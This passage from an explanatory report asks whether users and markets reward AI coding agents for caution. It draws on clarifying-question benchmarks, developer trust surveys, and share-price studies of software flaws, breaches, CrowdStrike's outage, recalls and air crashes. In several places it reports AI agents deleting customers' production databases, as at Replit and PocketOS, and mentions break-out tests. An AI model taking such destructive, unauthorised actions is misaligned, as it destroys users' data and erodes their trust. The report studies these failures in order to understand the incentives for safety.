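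Asking questions improved the agents' performance by up to 74% compared with working from the shortened description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 did 89% as well with questions as it did with the full description, while Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, did only 54% as well. Claude Sonnet 4 also took more steps when it could ask questions, an average of 75 compared with 65 when it could not.

The agents asked questions because their instructions required it. Without an instruction to ask, they usually went ahead even when a lot of information was missing. Most also struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this well, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. Agents need this skill to know when to ask, because an agent that can't recognize a gap will either guess or ask about everything.

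Some questions would also have wasted a real user's time. Agents could ask which files needed changing, although they could find this out by searching the code. Qwen 3 Coder asked for and received file locations for about 19% of the problems, but often searched for the files anyway. It solved 52% of the problems for which it received locations, compared with 55% of the others.

More recent models seem better at finding out what a user wants. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests agents with a simulated user, based on real coding sessions, who starts with incomplete instructions, reveals more over time and criticizes the work. Leading models uncovered most of the user's goals. When they failed, missing information was rarely the only cause. They introduced bugs, forgot requirements, or broke working code as feedback accumulated. These agents would often gain more from remembering earlier answers than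 from asking more questions.

These results probably overstate how much asking helps in practice. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that vague requests from real users usually contain more technical detail than the shortened versions used in their study, so real users' answers may add less. Simulated users also never get tired or annoyed, so c, the burden of interrupting the user in the formula for when a question is worth asking, is close to zero. *ClarEval* (2026) partly addresses the problem by scoring how efficiently a coding agent gets its answers. But the agent is also told to ask when instructions are unclear, so the scores measure the quality of its questions better than its inclination to ask them.

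Clarifying questions can also miss the most serious risk of data loss. Ruth's agent might ask which of two duplicate accounts to keep, and her answer would improve the script, but the exchange would not reveal that the script was about to run on the production database. These tests measure whether the finished software works, not whether the agent destroyed anything along the way.

### Questions put to real people

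The clearest sign that people prefer an agent that asks comes from meetings. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), a virtual co-host tried to help participants who were speaking less than others. When asked to choose, all but one of these quieter participants preferred a co-host that asks them questions to one that simply intervenes, even though they had just had to answer its questions in a meeting.

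They lost nothing by making this choice, however, and a mistaken intervention could have embarrassed them in front of colleagues. A programmer working alone doesn't face that risk and may care more about finishing quickly. The researchers also recommend yes-or-no questions because these take the least effort to answer. That is sensible for a meeting, but yes-or-no prompts are also the easiest to approve without reading, so they may be a poor choice before a destructive action.

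People disagree about when questions are a nuisance. In *EgoAsk* (2026), participants tidied a room while a household robot asked them where things belonged. One found "chatting while working quite pleasant" and was more bothered by questions afterwards. Another found the detailed questions "a bit disruptive", and a third had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first. One wanted a way to pause the questions when busy. Another suggested that, during the task, the robot ask only about things whose place varies, which is close to calibrated asking.

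A coding agent could follow these preferences for most questions, such as by saving questions about file names for the end. But it would have to ask about deleting the customer table before doing so, because the answer would be useless afterward. A vendor that lets users choose when to answer questions would therefore need an exception for destructive actions, and some users would dislike that exception.

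One participant also complained that the robot said "Okay, I've remembered it" without saying what it had remembered. An agent can create the same doubt if it accepts an answer without showing how its plan has changed. For example, Ruth might tell her agent to leave live data alone and reasonably want to see which database it now plans to use.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) logged 1,004 exchanges between programmers and an agent that could start a conversation itself. It defines a disruption as something the agent initiated that the programmer stopped to deal with, found unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed. Counting disruptions measures annoyance better than counting prompts, because it excludes useful questions. But it would be misleading for rare dangers, because a sensible warning that a programmer dismissed would count as a disruption.

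Most participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues preferred checks during a task to a single check at the end. This study comes closest to testing an agent that asks at the right moments. But six of each participant's seven trials contained errors, and the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the result may not carry over to months of ordinary use. The participants were also recruited from a university community, and 85% of them used language models at least weekly.

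### Low trust and daily use

Surveys show that developers use AI heavily but don't trust it much. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered its question about trust.

| Do you trust the output of AI tools or agents? | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
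| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's 2026 survey counts 87% of respondents as having some trust in AI, up from 31% in 2025, but the answer options changed between the surveys. Someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks counts as trusting it in 2026 but might have chosen an answer expressing distrust in 2025. The 6.6% who trust AI with important decisions are a better guide to how many people would let an agent work unsupervised on something valuable.

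According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them every day. Developers can use a tool daily and still distrust it, because they can choose work that is easy to check. When they develop with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know well, and only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot production systems.

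Developers who keep agents away from live data have little to lose from a careless agent, so they have less reason to demand caution from vendors. But they are also potential customers for an agent they could trust with that data. Since almost half of respondents trust output they can easily verify, a vendor might win these developers over more readily with a clear preview of each change than with an agent that asks more questions.

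The publicized deletions don't seem to have made developers much more worried. *Stack Overflow Survey* (ADTmag, 2026) reports that 87% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which ran before Lemkin lost his database, were already concerned about the accuracy of agents' information. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% of 1,100 respondents to a smaller Stack Overflow survey a year later worried about agents' accuracy and security. The samples differ, so the small fall means little. Use of agents at work rose sharply between the surveys, although most organisations still limited agents' autonomy.

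The other large survey, by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, covered more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. It found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily, according to ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた* (2026). Since January, the share using Claude Code had risen from 18% to 39% and the share using Codex from 3% to 16%, while the share using Cursor had fallen from 18% to 12%.

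Such large changes within months suggest that developers can switch coding agents fairly easily, which the market argument requires. They are not evidence that developers switched for safety. The PocketOS deletion in April involved both Cursor and an Anthropic model, yet Cursor lost users while Claude Code's share more than doubled. Cursor's largest fall was in China, from 28% to 16%, and JetBrains' figures don't show why. Awareness of Codex rose from 27% to 65% over the same months, which could explain much of its growth.

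Business customers seem to have become more cautious in the summer of 2026. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% already let agents make certain production changes without human review, relying on automated evaluations alone, or were preparing to do so within a year. In August, the figure was 56%.

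The fall followed the Hugging Face break-in, but the timing alone doesn't show that the break-in caused it. The figure also combines current practice with plans, so much of the fall could come from companies that postponed a plan rather than restored human review. These companies were restricting their own use of agents, which would put pressure on a vendor only if the vendor lost sales or if customers began asking for safeguards.

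All these surveys warrant some caution. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part and hear about the survey mainly through the company's site, blog and emails. Surveys of current users also miss people who have given up on agents.

### Whether anyone would pay for caution

None of these experiments or surveys measures whether people would pay more for an agent, or switch to it, because it is more cautious. This leaves a gap in the evidence that users reward agents for asking questions at the right times. People may lose trust after an error and may like a good question, but neither affects a vendor's revenue unless it changes what people buy.

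Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments come closest to measuring how much people will give up to avoid a machine that errs, because participants had real money at stake. In the first experiment, people who chose their own forecasts gave up about 40 cents of an expected $1.78. However, they didn't know how much they were giving up, and their forecasts were less accurate than the machine's. Users put off by an agent's errors could similarly go back to doing the work by hand, and make their own mistakes, rather than switch to a safer vendor.

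Users' behavior with existing products also leaves it unclear whether they want a more cautious agent. Many Claude Code users loosened or switched off its approval prompts, which suggests that they wouldn't have paid for them. But those prompts covered nearly every change, and the same users might value an agent that interrupted them twice a month. Lemkin's return to Replit is ambiguous too, because Replit had added safeguards by then.

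A vendor could test this by offering business customers an agent that asks only before destructive actions, at a randomly chosen extra price. Half the customers would also see how often the agent had destroyed data with and without those questions. The small software company in the earlier example should be willing to pay up to $9,600 a year more for a careful agent. If only the informed customers paid anything near what the protection was worth to them, publishing failure rates could make caution profitable. If even they refused to pay $500, better information would not be enough, and vendors would need another reason to be careful, such as liability for the damage. The vendor should run the trial for at least a year, because customers who pay in the first month may cancel if nothing goes wrong for several months.

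## Whether buyers punished safety failures in other industries

Cars, aircraft and older kinds of software have been on sale long enough for researchers to follow companies for years after a failure. The companies' share prices often fell, typically by about 1%. Evidence that customers left is weaker, even after failures as public as an air crash.

### How an event study works

Most of this research uses event studies, which compare the change in a company's share price after bad news with the change that the wider market would predict. The difference is the abnormal return:

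abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Researchers estimate a and b from the share's earlier movements, and b measures how strongly the share moves with the market. Suppose an agent vendor's shares fall 4% on the day its agent deletes a hospital's records, while the market falls 1%. If a is zero and b is 1.5, the expected return is −1.5%, so the abnormal return is −2.5%. Researchers add up each company's abnormal returns over a few days and average the totals across many companies.

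One failure is rarely enough to show an effect. If a stock's daily return typically differs from the prediction by 2.5 percentage points, its three-day return typically differs by about 4.3 points, which would hide a loss of 1%. Averaging over 165 failures reduces the typical error to about a third of a point.

The method works only for companies with publicly traded shares, so it could not have measured what the database deletions cost Replit or Railway, which were both private. It also leaves out harm to outsiders unless investors expect the company to pay for it. A share price can fall because of expected lawsuits, fines and new rules as well as lost sales, so a fall does not by itself show that buyers punished the company.

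### Software flaws and stolen data

The closest match to a faulty agent is a security flaw in a vendor's own software. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, studied nearly 150 announcements of such flaws. The vendor's share price fell about 0.6% on average. The loss was larger if the flaw was severe or if the vendor had no fix ready, was small, or faced more competition.

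For a vendor worth $10 billion, 0.6% is $60 million, which would pay for a lot of testing. But investors may also penalize openness about flaws. TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008) describes research by the security firm McAfee, which found that Microsoft's shares were routinely lower on the days it released security fixes. The dips were small and short-lived.

Researchers have studied data breaches in more detail, though the companies that lose customers' data are often retailers or banks rather than software vendors. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) identified 307 attacks between 2005 and 2017 in which outsiders obtained personal data from American companies, and measured the share-price reaction to 165 of them. Shares fell 0.8% on average over three days. They fell 1.1% when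 the attackers obtained financial data such as card numbers, and showed no clear loss otherwise.

Kamiya and colleagues also calculate that 75 attacks cost shareholders $104 billion, about 99% of it beyond recorded costs such as investigations and penalties. These figures may overstate the damage to reputation, because they include only attacks after which share prices fell, and cost records existed for only 21 of the 75. Among those 21, 93% of the loss was beyond recorded costs.

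The studies disagree about how long the damage lasts. Kamiya and colleagues compared companies that had lost financial data with similar companies that had not been attacked. The victims' credit ratings were about a third of a notch lower in the year of the attack and three-quarters of a notch lower two years later. Their sales growth fell by about three percentage points, although that estimate is only weakly significant.

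*Hacking Corporate Reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2024) found longer-lasting damage. After 287 breaches between 1999 and 2015, companies' market values stayed lower relative to their book values for up to five years. Consumers also rated the affected brands lower. But the study's evidence that customers left comes from a wider set of corporate scandals.

Christos Makridis reached a very different result in *Do data breaches damage reputation?* (2021), which covers 45 companies. Reputation rose by 26% to 29% after an average breach and fell by 5% to 9% after the largest ones. As background, Makridis notes that there was little evidence of a lasting decline in financial performance or share prices after breaches.

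Much of this disagreement probably comes from what each study measured. The reputation scores came from a survey of senior business executives, according to *Any Publicity is Good Publicity?* (Makridis, 2020), an earlier account of the research. The scores partly reflect how familiar the executives were with a company, so a breach could raise its score by putting its name in the news. A customer deciding whether to renew a contract may react differently. The finding about the largest breaches fits better with the other studies, since all three found harm after serious losses of data.

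Breaches did make companies more careful in some ways. Kamiya and colleagues found that boards became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risks across the whole company, and that the increase was 29 points two years after the attack.

Some of the ways companies responded to breaches did nothing for security. In *Hacking corporate reputations*, the published version of their study, Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026) report that companies improved IT security after a breach but also gave more to charity and to politicians. They raised wages only if the breach had exposed employees' records. An agent vendor could similarly win back goodwill with refunds or donations without changing its agent.

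Shares in the victim's rivals also fell, by about 0.4% over the three days around an attack, which suggests that investors saw a problem with the industry as well as with the victim. This fits the theory of shared reputation.

### Microsoft's turn to security

In 2001, the Code Red and Nimda worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, infected hundreds of thousands of machines through flaws in Microsoft's web-server software. Gartner, a research firm that advises corporate technology buyers, told businesses hit by both worms to start looking for alternatives to that software.

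On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent employees a memo called *Trustworthy Computing*. He wrote that when the company had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Windows division then stopped most new development for about two months while about 8,500 people took security training and searched the code for flaws. Microsoft put the cost at about $100 million.

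Under the program, Windows Server 2003 came with the web server switched off unless the customer installed it, and a 2004 update to Windows XP turned on a firewall by default. These changes came too late to stop another two damaging worms, Slammer and Blaster, in 2003.

Pressure from customers is the most convincing explanation for Microsoft's change of course. Most people could not easily stop using Windows on their desktops, but companies choosing a web server could use Apache, a free rival that was already more popular. Lawsuits were a weaker threat, because Microsoft's licences disclaimed most liability and a prominent class action over its security came only in October 2003. The government applied pressure partly as a customer. The US Air Force, a very large buyer, pressed Microsoft for safer products in 2002.

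Microsoft's caution lasted for years, but not across the whole company. In 2023, hackers linked to China read US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the company had drifted away from the principles in Gates's memo. Microsoft then expanded a new security program and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, this time plainly in part because of government pressure.

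### CrowdStrike after the 2024 outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, it distributed a faulty data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but customers had to repair many of the machines by hand.

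Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages and let customers delay them, but it did neither for the data files it often sent out to help the program recognize new threats. Five days after the outage, it promised to release these files in stages too, so that a fault would appear on a few machines before it reached the rest. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (August 2024) reported that the company had added the stages and given customers control over when they received the files.

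This closely resembles Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion. Each company already had a precaution on one route and extended it to a second after a public failure. Such fixes are cheap, so a vendor may make them even if it expects to lose few customers without them.

Few of CrowdStrike's customers left after the outage. In the following quarter, the company kept about 97% of its existing subscription revenue, down by less than half a percentage point. The outage mainly hurt new business, measured by the net increase in annual recurring revenue.

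| Quarter ending 31 October | Net new recurring revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $223 million |
| 2024 | $153 million |
| 2025 | $265 million |
| 2026 | $419 million |

CrowdStrike added 31% less recurring revenue in the 2024 quarter than a year before. CrowdStrike (2025) reported that the increase had more than recovered a year later. *CrowdStrike Aktie*, an investor site's account of the 2026 results, puts total recurring revenue at $6.26 billion, up 27% in a year.

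Replacing CrowdStrike would have meant removing its program from every machine, installing another and retraining staff. The company also offered affected customers extra products and flexible terms. According to the summary in StatementDog's *CrowdStrike Holdings Inc (CRWD) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a record of CrowdStrike's December 2025 call with analysts, management credited this compensation program with spreading Flex, a subscription that makes it easier to add more CrowdStrike products. Customers who accepted the offer may therefore have become harder for rivals to win over.

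Rising demand also helped CrowdStrike recover. In its results for the quarter to April (CrowdStrike, 2026), chief executive George Kurtz called the period "the Mythos moment", after the Anthropic model, and presented the company as essential to adopting AI safely. The recovery therefore doesn't show that customers had stopped caring about the outage. Some may have stayed because the staged releases satisfied them, and others because they needed protection and disliked the alternatives.

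Political pressure began on 22 July 2024, two days before CrowdStrike promised the staged releases, when leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee wrote to Kurtz asking him to testify. Another CrowdStrike executive testified in September. Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at $500 million, sued only in October, but CrowdStrike could have foreseen from the start that it would face lawsuits and that customers would not tolerate a second outage. The timing therefore doesn't show whether it was responding to fear of customers, Congress or the courts. CrowdStrike argued that its contract with Delta capped its liability at a small fraction of the airline's claim. If courts enforce such caps, pressure on vendors to be careful must come more from the threat of losing future sales.

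### Recalls and air crashes

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman studied recalls of cars and drugs. They estimated that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of a recall, such as repairing the cars or destroying the drugs. They also found losses among competitors.

The result for cars weakened when *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers: A Reexamination* (George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly, 1988) corrected problems in the recall data and found little evidence of significant losses. For drugs, *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements* (David Dranove and Chris Olsen, 1994) argued that share prices fell because investors expected tougher regulation. If so, drug companies still had a reason to be careful, but it came from the threat of regulation rather than from customers.

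Air crashes should be a much easier test for the market argument, since they are widely reported and passengers can usually switch airlines. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988) studied fatal crashes of U.S. airlines between 1960 and 1985. After a crash, the airline's shares fell by about 1%, far less than the harm to society. Passengers hardly reacted to crashes before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and there is only weak evidence that they avoided the airline involved after deregulation.

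Passengers may have been sensible to keep flying. They can infer little about an airline's accident rate from a single crash, just as a software company can infer little about its agent's failure rate from a year without an accidental deletion. But an airline that expects passengers to reason this way has less reason to worry that a crash will lose it customers. The great improvement in airline safety is therefore probably due more to regulation, accident investigation and better aircraft than to passengers switching airlines.

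The penalty for a failure also depends on who was at fault. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) separated crashes caused by the airline from other crashes and found that share prices fell significantly only when the airline was at fault. Investors can make this distinction because official investigators examine each crash and publish their findings. After the PocketOS deletion, the public had mainly the founder's account and Railway's.

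### Whether companies learn from failure

A company may become safer after a failure even if nobody punishes it, because its engineers find out what went wrong. Pamela Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee tested this with car recalls in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004). They measured learning by whether regulators later forced fewer recalls on a carmaker. Carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from forced ones. Haunschild and Rhee think this is partly because carmakers investigate the causes less thoroughly when a regulator orders the recall.

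Carmakers that recall cars voluntarily may also have been more careful to begin with, so the comparison does not prove that regulators should hold back. Still, it suggests that how a vendor responds matters. A vendor that looks for similar weaknesses may learn more than one that fixes only the fault in a viral post. OpenAI's break-out tests during its September pause, for example, uncovered flaws that had not caused the original incident.

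*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit improved more after failures than after successes, and forgot what they learned from failures more slowly. The lessons of failure still faded, so a company that has gone a long time without an accident can't rely on what it learned from the last one.

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) describes a cycle in pharmaceutical companies. A serious error makes a company pay more attention to safety, but as time passes without another, the company gradually turns its attention back to innovation.

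Agent vendors may forget safety lessons faster than rocket makers because they replace their models every few months. Safe behavior trained into one model can weaken in the next. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored lower than GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites. Limits built into the platform are easier to keep. Replit's agent can't write to the production database whichever model it uses, so that limit works even if people forget the 2025 deletion.

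### How well these cases fit AI agents

Four conditions affect how far each finding applies to agents, and none of the older industries matches agents on all of them.

| Case | Do outsiders see the failure? | Is it clear whom to blame? | Can buyers switch easily? | Is the market growing fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Yes, once someone publishes them | Usually | Often not | Often |
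| Data breaches | Often late | Usually, though a supplier may be at fault | Depends on the business | Varies |
| Microsoft's worms | Yes | Yes | More easily for servers than desktops | Yes |
| CrowdStrike's outage | Within hours | Yes | No | Yes |
| Car and drug recalls | Yes | Yes | At the next purchase | Slowly |
| Air crashes | Immediately | After an investigation | Usually | Moderately |
| Rocket launches | Usually | Usually | Seldom | Varies |
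| Agent deletions | Only if the victim speaks up | Often not | Easily for a coding agent, less so for a platform | Very fast |

CrowdStrike's experience is most relevant to companies such as Replit and Railway, which host customers' live systems. It suggests that such a vendor will quickly add a cheap safeguard after a public failure, keep most of its customers and lose some new business for a few quarters. An agent platform might be growing too fast to notice even that loss. CrowdStrike's recurring revenue grew by 23% in the year to October 2025, whereas Sacra estimates that Replit's grew almost sixteenfold in ten months.

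Telang and Wattal's findings are a better guide for coding agents that customers can easily replace. Vendors in competitive markets lost more market value after a flaw became public, so Cursor would probably lose more than a harder-to-replace platform if its agent deleted a customer's data. But the study covers published flaws in products with a known maker, whereas an agent's failure may involve several vendors.

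The airline evidence counts most against the market argument. A crash is more visible than a deleted database, investigators establish the cause, and the victims include the airline's own customers, yet few passengers seem to have switched airlines. Businesses might react more strongly, because a company that depends on an agent every day has more reason to study its failures than someone who flies twice a year has to study crashes. Microsoft's case supports this, since its corporate buyers had expert advice and enough purchasing power for Microsoft to take their complaints seriously.

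Car recalls are the least applicable comparison for AI agents, because the law requires carmakers to tell regulators and owners about safety defects. When Railway's customer antjanlaban lost a production database, nobody else received such a notice, including the next customer who encountered the same command.
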